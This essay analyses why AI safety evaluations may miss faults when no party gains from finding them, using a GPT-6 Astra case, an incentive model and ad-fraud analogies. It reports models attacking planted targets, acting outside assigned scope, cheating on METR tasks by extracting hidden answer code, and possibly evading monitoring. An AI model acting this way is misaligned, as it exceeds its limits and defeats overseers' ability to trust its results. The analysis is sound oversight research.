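# AI Safety Oversight When No Party Gains from Finding Problems

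## Who takes part in an AI safety evaluation and what each gains from a good result

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious harm, or tends to, and how well its developer has guarded against that. For example, testers may check whether a model can break into a secured computer network, or whether it ignores a limit its user has set. Most of this work concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. These developers use the results to decide when to release a model and with what safeguards. Everyone else has to rely on the published results, often only a summary, to decide whether to trust the model.

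Four parties take part. The developer builds the model and sells access to it. The evaluator tests the model, and is called a third-party evaluator if it is an organization outside the developer. The customer is a company or public agency that wants to use the model in its own work. The regulator is a government body that has the power to examine the model, or has at least been invited to. In the short run, each of them is better off with a clean report, meaning a result that gives no reason to delay, restrict or withdraw the model.

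### One model from first test to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company and some of its outside testers have published accounts of the testing, which makes Astra a convenient example.

The fullest account is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), employees could not use Astra widely as a coding agent until it had passed a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which checks for unauthorized behavior and halts the rollout if the model fails, and then completed a period of restricted use. In one of the company's tests, researchers took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and planted an extra target in the system that runs the exercise. A well-behaved model leaves that target alone, even if it repeatedly fails at the real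 problem. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4 percent of the time with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two planted targets in one unusual kind of exercise are limited evidence about other tasks. For internal tests like this one, OpenAI decides what to test, pays for it, sees every result and chooses which ones to publish.

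OpenAI also brought in outside evaluators. Gray Swan, a security firm, tried 1,810 attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks got through to Astra an estimated 8.5 percent of the time, against 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other outside results were less comforting. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that measures offensive hacking skill, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, where its predecessor had solved 34. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra would still pursue actions outside its assigned scope.

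OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the independent evaluations as open-ended, with each outside team applying its own methods, but OpenAI chooses whom to invite and how much to show them. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI also set out four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time to fix a finding before publication. OpenAI offers to pay all of its assessors, in money or usage credits, and some decline.

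OpenAI keeps the most control over publication. In the contract excerpts it has released, the contract's terms and anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. The assessor needs written approval before publishing. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved a report on GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR understood the review to cover only confidentiality, and it changed none of its conclusions. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

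Governments also test models largely by invitation. In the United States, a small Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does the testing. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary scheme in which the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it. The order expressly creates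 no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The public learns little from this stage. The center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In September, the White House had still not released the testing framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

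OpenAI then wrote up the results, deciding which outside findings to include and at what length. It published the card on the day of the release, so most customers couldn't read about Astra's risks until the model was already on the market. The card does disclose unfavorable findings. In the opening summary, also posted separately as *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking capability and concedes that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It released the model anyway, with added safeguards. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark in the card because it had misconfigured the test.

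### What a clean report is worth

A clean report lets the developer release on schedule. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), it also helps win over hesitant companies and government agencies and may serve as evidence in court. A developer that alone knows about a fault can repair it, or ignore it and spend nothing, but it can lose a sale or the release itself if customers, regulators or the public find out.

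A good result helps the evaluator keep its working relationship with the AI company and the early access that makes its findings worth reading. An embarrassing finding puts future access at risk. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favorable assessments.

If an evaluation finds no faults, a customer can buy the model without running expensive tests of its own. If the model later does damage, the customer can cite the report as evidence that it took reasonable care. If the evaluation does find a fault, the customer has to delay its project, find another supplier, or justify going ahead anyway.

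Regulators differ a little from the other parties because protecting the public is part of their job. Still, a clean report lets a government encourage an industry it values without political conflict. If a fault is reported, the government must either restrict the industry or justify not doing so. The White House has said, in a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, that overseeing AI models "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

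None of the four parties wants a disaster, and each could lose a lot in one. But some of the damage would fall on people who took no part in the test or the sale, such as someone whose network a criminal breaks into using the model.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks is one example. Evaluation is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues apply to any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model or of the organization that operates it. It includes benchmarks as well as probing by biologists or hackers who follow their own hunches.

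An evaluation can involve a great deal of judgment even when its result is a number. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. On these tasks GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can reliably measure. METR published both figures and treated neither as a robust measurement. An evaluator with a stake in the result could have reported only the figure it preferred. Thurnherr and colleagues argue more generally that a developer's conflict of interest can affect how an evaluation is designed, run and interpreted.

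An audit covers the company as well as the model. The auditor checks the developer's claims and practices against a standard, using internal records, staff interviews and other non-public material. Brundage and colleagues concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for frontier AI at the end of 2025. They define four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, and count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of the lowest level. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

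Who does the testing, and on whose terms, also matters. In internal testing, the developer does the testing itself. In commissioned testing, the developer invites an outside organization to test, usually before release and under contract, with or without payment. An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has promised this kind of access, but its pilot program appears much more restrictive.

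Fully external testing needs nobody's permission because the tester uses a model that is already public. This kind of testing is less common at METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 labeled "Partnership" and three labeled "No company involvement". Those three all concern Chinese models that anyone can download.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check the result

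A skeptical reader of the Astra card cannot repeat many of its tests. For example, OpenAI ran the planted-prize test with the safeguards off, but ordinary users get the model with the safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators have only the access that any user has. Some questions require far more access. METR worries that future models might look better behaved because they have learned to evade the developer's monitoring. It considers this impossible to check with ordinary pre-release testing, because the necessary information is in the developer's internal systems.

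Developers can also withhold access they have granted before. In late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to give the UK's AI Security Institute their new models to test. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a new model. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted an American review to come first.

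*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. System cards often leave out details of method, and some do not name the outside evaluators, so readers cannot ask them about it. Some of this secrecy has good reasons. A full account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon could itself help someone make one, and developers have trade secrets to protect. But readers cannot tell whether a gap in a system card protects the public or the company.

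Other checks are too expensive for most outside organizations to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organizations outside the major laboratories have the equipment or expertise for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and evidence. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments and recorded which recommendations it rejected and why. But the assessors had no results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

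Models also change quickly. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and less than ten weeks later Astra replaced Sol as OpenAI's most capable broadly released model. Nineteen days after that, OpenAI added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to Astra's system card. Companies also update models already on sale, often without giving outside evaluators a chance to retest them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even an outsider who finds the money and access to evaluate a model may finish when few people still use it.

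That leaves the checking mostly to people who helped produce the result or are waiting to act on it. If all four parties gain from a clean report, there may be no one with a reason to look for faults.

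## When nobody able to look wants to find the fault: a definition and a worked example

A party that reports a fault usually loses something by doing so. If it keeps quiet and the product ships, it bears some of the damage instead. A purely selfish party therefore has reason to report only if its share of the damage would be larger than its loss from reporting.

An evaluation can therefore fail without anyone lying when two conditions hold. First, each party i that is able to look would lose more from a reported fault (Lᵢ) than it expects to lose from the later harm if nobody reports the fault (hᵢ), so Lᵢ > hᵢ. Second, the total harm to everyone, H, is greater than the sum of the Lᵢ.

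If the total harm from the fault were smaller than what the parties able to look would together lose from a report, silence would be sensible. The condition also requires that some of the harm fall on other people. If these parties bore all of it, at least one would lose more from the fault than from a report, and would want to report it.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI model has a fault that would cause $500 million in expected harm if the developer released the model. Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $5 billion in damage counts as $500 million. Reporting the fault would prevent all of this harm, because the developer would have to fix the model or hold it back. These figures are invented.

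| Party | Harm it bears if nobody reports | Cost of a report | Net gain from a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 75 | 120 | −45 |
| Evaluator | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Customer | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Regulator | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Outsiders | 390 | 0 | +390 |
| Everyone | 500 | 195 | +305 |

A report would cost the developer 120 in delays and lost sales but save it only 75 in lawsuits and lost trust. The evaluator, the customer and the regulator would also lose on balance, by smaller amounts. The world as a whole would gain 305. That figure may be too low, since some of the developer's lost sales would go to a rival.

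Making the test free wouldn't help. If there is a 20 percent chance that the fault exists, and any fault found will become public, looking would still cost the developer 9 on average (a fifth of 45).

The four parties can't solve the problem by bargaining either. A report would save them 110 in harm but cost them 195, leaving them 85 worse off together. They can pay each other to divide that loss differently, but any deal leaves at least one party worse off than silence would, and that party will refuse. The money would have to come from outsiders, who would gain 390 from a report and could easily cover the 85. But they are scattered, most of them don't know they are at risk, and nobody has told them about the fault.

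The result changes if the developer bears more of the harm. Suppose courts make it compensate more of the victims, so that its share doubles to 150 and the outsiders' share falls to 315. Reporting the fault now saves the developer 150 and costs it 120, so it would report on its own if it has the money or insurance to pay the damages. The other three parties still prefer silence, but one willing party is enough if it can both look and publish. However, the developer gains only 30 from a report while the other three lose 40 in total, so in principle they could pay it 35 to keep quiet. No such deal is possible once the developer's share exceeds 160, because its gain from reporting is then larger than their loss.

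### Faults that the developer can fix quietly

In the example so far, every fault found becomes public. But the developer's staff do much of the looking and can keep the results to themselves. A fault that only the developer knows about is a private finding, and one that reaches customers, regulators or the public is a reported finding.

Suppose the developer can repair the same fault for 10 before anyone else hears of it. It then gains 65 by finding the fault, so if the fault has a 20 percent chance of existing, the developer would pay up to 13 to search. The developer searches eagerly, the outsiders avoid the 390 of harm, and the condition doesn't hold. This is a serious problem for the argument that AI companies don't want to find faults. It may also explain some of the testing companies do without outside pressure, such as the alignment test GPT-6 Astra had to pass before wide use inside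 OpenAI, where a badly behaved agent would have done its first damage.

The incentive disappears when the repair is expensive. If the repair costs 90 and saves the developer only 75, the developer leaves the fault alone, although the world would gain 410 from the repair. A fault that a simple filter can block is probably cheap to repair, but one that requires retraining the model may not be. Patients behave similarly. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a study in which 33 to 47 percent of people wanted a medical test when there was no treatment for the condition, and 80 to 93 percent wanted it when there was one.

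A law requiring the developer to publish whatever it finds would also affect how hard it looks. If publishing still cost 120, the developer that gained 65 from finding the fault would now lose at least 45 and stop searching. News of a fault already repaired would probably cost it less than 120. The developer would keep searching as long as the search, the repair and the publicity together cost less than the harm it expected to avoid.

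Economists have found the same problem in other markets. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that a seller will decline to test its product only if disclosure is mandatory. Without a disclosure rule, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes to clear itself. With the rule, buyers can infer from silence only that the seller hasn't tested. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) also finds that firms learn more about their products' risks when they may keep bad results to themselves, although consumers would benefit from seeing what firms already know.

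More testing isn't always worth its cost. A seller who can hide bad results may test just to get a better price, even if the results do nothing to improve the product. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, therefore distinguishes information that can raise a thing's value from mere foreknowledge, and concludes that sellers should have to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* considers owners who know more than buyers even before they investigate, as AI developers surely do, and finds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome in their case.

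These results don't fully carry over to AI, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. In Matthews and Postlewaite, the seller tests because its buyers are suspicious. But the customer in the example bears only 25 of the 500 in harm and would lose 40 from a report, so it has little reason to press a silent developer.

### Fraud, conflicts of interest, capture and lack of means

Fraud requires someone to say what they know to be false, but when nobody able to look wants to find the fault, everyone can avoid looking and then honestly report that they found nothing. The boundary blurs when silence gradually turns into lying. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how this could happen over several years to an auditor, the outside accountant who checks a company's financial reports. In the first year, the auditor lets through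 a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year, it overlooks something just past the edge, partly to justify its earlier decision. In the third year, it approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up together. The auditor had a reason to stay silent from the start, but its conduct is fraud by the third year at the latest, because it then knows that the accounts break the rules.

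In an ordinary conflict of interest, someone's duty conflicts with their own gain, but another party is able to look and would profit from exposing the fault. Stock analysts in 2000 are hard to classify. The NASDAQ index fell 41 percent that year, yet according to figures that Moore and colleagues cite, 99 percent of brokerage analysts' recommendations were still "strong buy," "buy" or "hold." The analysts' employers and the companies they covered both gained from the optimism, but an investor who doubts a company's published accounts can bet against its shares. This was therefore an ordinary conflict of interest when public documents revealed the problem, but much closer to a case where nobody able to look wants to find the fault when the evidence was available only inside the company.

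Regulatory capture means that an industry has gained control of the agency that is supposed to restrain it. In the example, the prospect of a political fight is enough to keep the regulator quiet, even without capture. A dispute in 2000 shows how closely the two situations can resemble each other. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to ban auditors from selling a list of other services to the companies they audit. The major accounting firms lobbied hard and sharply increased their political donations, and members of Congress pressed the commission to retreat. It settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors. The firms didn't control the commission's aims, since it had wanted to act, but they made acting politically harder. Capture is one way a regulator can come to lose more by reporting a fault than it would from its share of the harm, but the same condition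 can arise from other causes.

An evaluator that lacks skill or money would like to find the fault but can't. The test of unwillingness is whether an evaluator would look if looking were free. Golman and colleagues define active avoidance in a similar way: a person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Many people who fail to look don't meet that standard. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had been tested never returned for the result, but only 23 percent of those who didn't return said they had stayed away out of fear.

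Organizations are harder to classify because they choose what to spend money on. A program to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay built a complex computer model, which showed the water steadily improving. Water samples showed no discernible change, but the program spent little on the field measurements that could have confirmed the failure. It may have seemed to lack money for measurement, but it had enough to build the model.

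### What the simple sum leaves out

The sum treats the parties as separate, so it leaves out private deals between them. The economist Jean Tirole modeled such deals in 1986. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires a supervisor to watch an agent who does the work. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent could be, and can hide this proof but not forge it. If the proof would hurt the agent, the agent can pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent that, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least as much as the agent would.

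Rewarding the evaluator is therefore harder than the table suggests. Suppose a foundation offers it 40 for reporting the fault. The evaluator now gains 25 from a report, but the developer still loses 45, so the developer can promise the evaluator 35 in future work and both are better off if the fault goes unreported. The reward must exceed 60 to stop the developer from outbidding it. The two may not need to discuss the matter if the evaluator understands that the developer rehires friendly firms. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring, which leaves no hidden evidence for anyone to discover later. Both models also assume a principal who sets the supervisor's terms. In AI evaluation, the public comes closest to that role, but the developer usually writes the contract.

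Even without a deal, people may prefer not to know. In one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, participants chose between a payment of 6 and a payment of 5. Depending on a hidden condition, taking the 6 would either cost another person 4 or give that person an extra 4. Participants could find out which, privately and for free, but only 56 percent did. More of them chose selfishly than when the experimenters showed everyone the consequences. In a follow-up, people were more willing to look when the generous choice cost them little, but raising the harm to the other person made no difference. This suggests that a large harm to outsiders may not be enough to make people look.

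Knowledge can also create legal liability. Golman and colleagues note that the law often holds people criminally responsible for negligence only if they knew of a danger or could reasonably be expected to know of it. Suppose a repair costs the developer 90, and releasing a known fault adds 30 in expected penalties to its 75 share of the harm. Once the developer finds the fault, it can report it for 120, release the model anyway for 105, or repair the fault for 90. It will choose the repair because of the penalty. But a developer that never looks bears only 75, which is 15 less than the repair. It will therefore search for faults that it expects to fix for 10 and avoid tests likely to reveal the expensive ones. A court could reduce this advantage by deciding which tests a reasonable developer would have run.

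Most evaluators probably don't think in these terms. Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors and that unconscious bias is far more common. People notice evidence for the conclusion they want and pick holes in the evidence against it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which is a problem for auditors, whose job is to approve accounts the client has prepared. The outside assessors who reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments were in a similar position. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party biased people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

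Penalties for lying won't deter people who think they are telling the truth. The calculation can also hold for an organization but not for the person doing the work. A large audit firm can survive losing one client, but the career of the partner who handles the account may depend on it. Evidence from real audits is less clear than evidence from the laboratory. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgment, but others disputed this, and Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

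Bias can also spread. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group that shares a project and receives the same news about it. Each member can accept bad news or ignore it and enjoy feeling hopeful for a while. If colleagues who ignore the news are making the outcome worse, the truth becomes more painful to face, so everyone else has more reason to ignore it too.

Let q be the probability of good news, θH and θL the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − α the weight of other people's choices in each member's payoff. For some levels of attachment to hope, the group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when

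(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

For example, if the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and other people's choices have a weight of 0.7, the right side is 7. If bad news is as likely as good, the left side is 10 and only one outcome is possible for the group. If bad news has a one-in-ten chance, the left side is 2, and two identical groups with the same facts could end up with opposite beliefs. Bénabou concludes that new and complex technologies are among the enterprises most prone to collective delusion when they usually pay off but carry a small risk of disaster.

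The model also complicates the lesson about doubling the developer's share of the harm. A worse outcome can shock a group out of denial, but if its members' fates are closely linked, it can also frighten a realistic group into denial. Bénabou acknowledges that no one had yet formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm or market, but the 2008 financial crisis provides suggestive evidence. Managers who worked on turning mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than lawyers and analysts outside that business. They are unlikely to have done so if they expected prices to collapse.

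### The argument as premises

The full argument concerns a particular fault in a particular model, and it has six premises:

1. Only the developer, the evaluator, the customer and the regulator can examine the model closely enough to find the fault.
2. Each of them would lose more from a report than it expects to lose from its own share of the harm.
3. The harm to everyone together is greater than the total cost of a report.
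4. The outsiders who would bear the rest of the harm can neither pay the four to find and report the fault nor force them to.
5. The developer can't find and repair the fault quietly for less than its own share of the harm.
6. Each of the four follows its own interest, knowingly or not, when that interest conflicts with duty or conscience.

If all six are true, the fault stays hidden or unrepaired and the world is worse off, even if nobody lied. If only the third is false, the four still keep quiet, but their silence does less damage than a report would. If any of the others is false, someone may have both the means and a reason to act. The answer can differ between two faults in the same model, because the developer may be able to repair one at almost no cost but the other only by delaying the release.

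## Losses that everyone tolerates: fake traffic and scams in online advertising

A company that buys an online ad to reach people wastes its money if the ad reaches a computer program instead. But the person who buys the ad is usually an employee, who may lose more by exposing the waste than by ignoring it. The condition from the previous section may therefore still hold, even though the company seems to have every reason to look for the problem.

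### How a company buys an online ad

Suppose a shoe company wants to advertise on news websites. It gives a budget to an advertising agency, which bids through a demand-side platform, a service that buys ads automatically. When someone opens a page on a news site, the site's owner, called the publisher, offers the empty ad space through an exchange. The platforms bid, and the winner's ad appears a moment later. The advertiser then pays for the "impression" (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*).

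The visitor may be a bot, a program that loads web pages. Some bots are harmless, such as those that index pages for search engines, while others exist to generate ad revenue. Many advertisers hire a verification vendor to screen out bots before the auction, or to identify them afterwards so the advertiser doesn't have to pay for them.

Nearly everyone in this chain benefits from more impressions. The publisher sells more space, and the platforms and exchanges collect more fees. An agency on commission earns more from a bigger budget. DoubleVerify, one of the largest verification vendors, charges for every thousand ads it measures (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). The marketing manager who approved the budget has to show results, usually as a number of views, clicks or app installs, and fake ones look as good as real ones until somebody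 finds out.

### What happened when Uber stopped paying

In 2017, Uber was spending $150 million a year on ads to persuade riders to install its app. Kevin Frisch, who ran this work, discovered by accident that most of the spending had little effect on installs. According to Daily Maverick (2021), Uber's chief executive kept shouting at him because the ads appeared on Breitbart, an alt-right website that Frisch had told the ad networks to avoid. To stop the shouting, Frisch turned off 10 percent of the spending and saw no effect. He then turned off $100 million and "basically saw no change" in installs, he said in an interview quoted in Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*. Many installs that Uber had credited to ads now appeared as "organic," meaning that the riders had come on their own. indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless* puts the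 final cut at $120 million.

This suggests that ad networks had been taking credit for riders who would have installed the app anyway. But Uber didn't run a controlled experiment, and some of the money may have gone to real ads that didn't work. Tech.co's *How Uber’s Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* points out that it can be impossible to tell fraud from ineffective ads.

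The courts helped only partly. Uber sued its agency, Fetch, for fraud in 2017 but later dropped the case, and Fetch sued Uber over unpaid invoices. Another company, Phunware, sued Uber for $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber countersued for fraud and racketeering, seeking up to $17 million plus punitive damages. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021), announced a multimillion-dollar win in that case. Even the full $17 million would have been a small part of what Uber had been spending each year for no visible benefit.

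### Why the buyer's own staff may not look

*Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2015) examines a kind of advertising that seemed much safer, because a merchant pays a commission to another website, the affiliate, only when a visitor follows its link and buys something. But a dishonest affiliate can plant false records of clicks on the computers of people who were going to buy anyway, and collect commissions on their purchases. eBay lost about $21 million to its two largest affiliates, and the men behind them both pleaded guilty. This kind of fraud is hard to tell from excellent work. LinkShare, a network that connects merchants with affiliates, gave awards for the fastest growth and three times in a row had to take one back because the winner was cheating.

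A merchant can have its own staff police the affiliates, hire an outside manager, or leave the job to the network. The network knows the most, because it sees what each affiliate does across all the merchants in the network. It also has the strongest reason to tolerate fraud. If it charges 20 percent of commissions for management and another 30 percent for tracking, it earns 50 cents on every extra dollar of commission. In-house staff, by contrast, mostly earn salaries, although some get a bonus if the program grows.

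To compare the three arrangements, Edelman and Brandi built software that browsed the web like an ordinary user. In early 2012, it loaded more than two million pages and found 4,815 rogue affiliates targeting 2,446 of the 4,523 merchants in the study. Network-run programs had less of the clear-cut cheating that contracts forbid than in-house programs did, though the difference was marginally significant and faded with more statistical controls. They had significantly more of the doubtful practices, such as registering a misspelling of a merchant's web address and claiming commission on customers who mistyped it. These practices were much more common than clear-cut cheating, so network-run programs had more fraud overall. Total fraud in programs run by outside managers did not differ significantly from that in in-house programs.

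The merchants chose their own arrangements, so other differences between them could explain part of the result, though Edelman and Brandi argue that few merchants choose with fraud in mind. In their explanation of the result, a network risks losing a customer who discovers a plain violation, as happened when eBay left its network after seven years. A customer is less likely to leave over a disputed practice. Paid checkers may therefore enforce clear rules fairly well and be lenient where they have to use judgment.

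In-house staff are a better check, but still a weak one. Edelman and Brandi know of hundreds of cases in which merchants accepted affiliate fraud as "unavoidable." The company would save money by exposing it, but the manager would have to explain why last year's excellent results were false, and might get a smaller budget. A paying customer is therefore a reliable check only if the person buying also bears the loss.

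### Small losses on billions of ads

In 2023, the Association of National Advertisers, a trade group for companies that buy ads, examined $123 million of automated ad spending by 21 advertisers. Only 36 cents of each dollar that entered a demand-side platform, the software used to buy the ads, effectively reached a consumer. Fees took 29 cents. The other 35 cents, only part of which was lost to fraud, went on ads that nobody could see, that vendors couldn't measure, that were shown to bots, or that appeared on websites built mainly to carry ads.

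The money bought 35.5 billion impressions, averaging about a third of a cent each. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites and apps, according to Reed Smith, which worked on the study. Few managers could inspect that many sites, and a single impression is worth too little to dispute. According to the study, advertisers were also at fault for putting low cost ahead of value. Bot views are cheap to supply, so they appeal to a manager who has to show a low price per thousand views.

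ANA (2024) reported that the share of ad spending that reached consumers rose by 7.9 percentage points after the study, although it was still less than half. This suggests that some buyers act when a body that represents them collects and publishes the figures.

### The vendors who sell protection from bots

The best-known test of the verification vendors is *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a March 2025 report by Adalytics, a company that sells its own ad analysis. Adalytics obtained records of the ads that websites showed to three harmless bots, which together had visited more than two million websites over more than seven years. Many of these ads, including some from the US Navy, carried code that referred to a paid bot-avoidance service.

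In this sample, the vendor Integral Ad Science labeled bots as human 17 percent of the time when they openly announced themselves as bots and 77 percent of the time when they didn't. In some cases the ad appeared even though the vendor had correctly identified the bot. Adalytics warned that it could not determine from its public data who was at fault or how common the problem was.

DoubleVerify replied in *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* that it removes ads served to bots from the bill after they appear, so seeing such an ad doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. Of the 115 examples that Adalytics had linked to its services, DoubleVerify found no sign of its own measurement in 62, couldn't check 10 because they were too old, and says it had caught the bot in the other 43. The Media Rating Council, which accredits ad measurement, also objected that the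 industry standard relies on filtering after the ad appears, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

The most important question, whether advertisers paid for bots, is still open. Adalytics says that invoices and records from some of its clients suggest they did, but it kept that private material out of its published results. Three buyers who spoke to AdExchanger for *Adalytics* said the vendors earn their fee either way.

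DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025. On April 27, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case proceed, including claims of false advertising and defamation. As Tushnet describes the ruling, the judge thought the report read more like an analysis than an advertisement and found some of DoubleVerify's allegations less than compelling. But Adalytics competes with DoubleVerify and has said that it publishes research partly to attract clients, which was enough for the case to proceed at this early stage. The commercial interest that gave Adalytics a reason to look for faults therefore also supports the case against it. Adalytics calls the suit an attempt to shut down criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

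Some companies in the chain have begun to use Adalytics themselves. In September 2026, the exchange BidSwitch offered its suppliers free Adalytics audits, according to *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026). The audits are optional, and BidSwitch earns money from the traffic they would examine.

Estimates of industry-wide losses deserve suspicion. Check My Ads, a group that worked with Adalytics, put the annual loss at about $84 billion. DoubleVerify traced this figure to Juniper Research and objected that it covered deliberate fraud, while the Adalytics report concerned harmless bots. An earlier Juniper estimate, which the ANA repeated, was $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year, with a forecast of $100 billion by 2023. Security firms such as Imperva and Akamai report that bots make up 40 to 50 percent of web traffic, but that total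 includes non-fraudulent bots. DoubleVerify reports that simple, known bots account for less than 1 percent of automated ad impressions.

A fraud-detection company benefits if customers believe that fraud is common in the market and rare among its own clients. Both the very high and the very low figures fit that interest. The same caution applies to the warnings of rapidly growing mobile fraud in MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026), in which industry executives called on Apple, Google and other app store owners to do more.

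### When a search engine profits from fake clicks

Advertisers on search engines usually pay for each click. Some clicks are fake, made to earn money for a website that carries the ads or to use up a competitor's budget. In 2006, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, described a "perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." He reasoned that advertisers would notice the bad clicks and lower their bids.

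In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu (2009) found that fake clicks do not change the search engine's revenue if advertisers know how many to expect. Suppose a search ad attracts 100 real clicks and is worth $1,000 to one advertiser and $600 to its only rival. The higher bidder wins and pays the rival's bid for each click. The rival bids $6 per click, so the search engine earns $600 from 100 clicks. If everyone expects another 25 fake clicks, the rival bids only $4.80, and the search engine still earns $600 from 125 clicks. In general, if the ad is worth Δ to the rival and attracts n real and r fake clicks, the rival bids Δ/(n + r) and the search engine earns Δ, however large r is.

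The result changes when the number of fake clicks is uncertain. Suppose there will be either none or 100, with equal probability. The rival can protect itself by limiting its budget to 100 clicks. Those clicks are worth $600 to it if all are real and $300 if half are fake, or $450 on average, so it can bid up to $4.50 per click. The stronger advertiser has so much to gain that it sets no budget limit. It pays $4.50 for each of an average of 150 clicks, or $675, and the search engine earns an extra $75 from the fraud.

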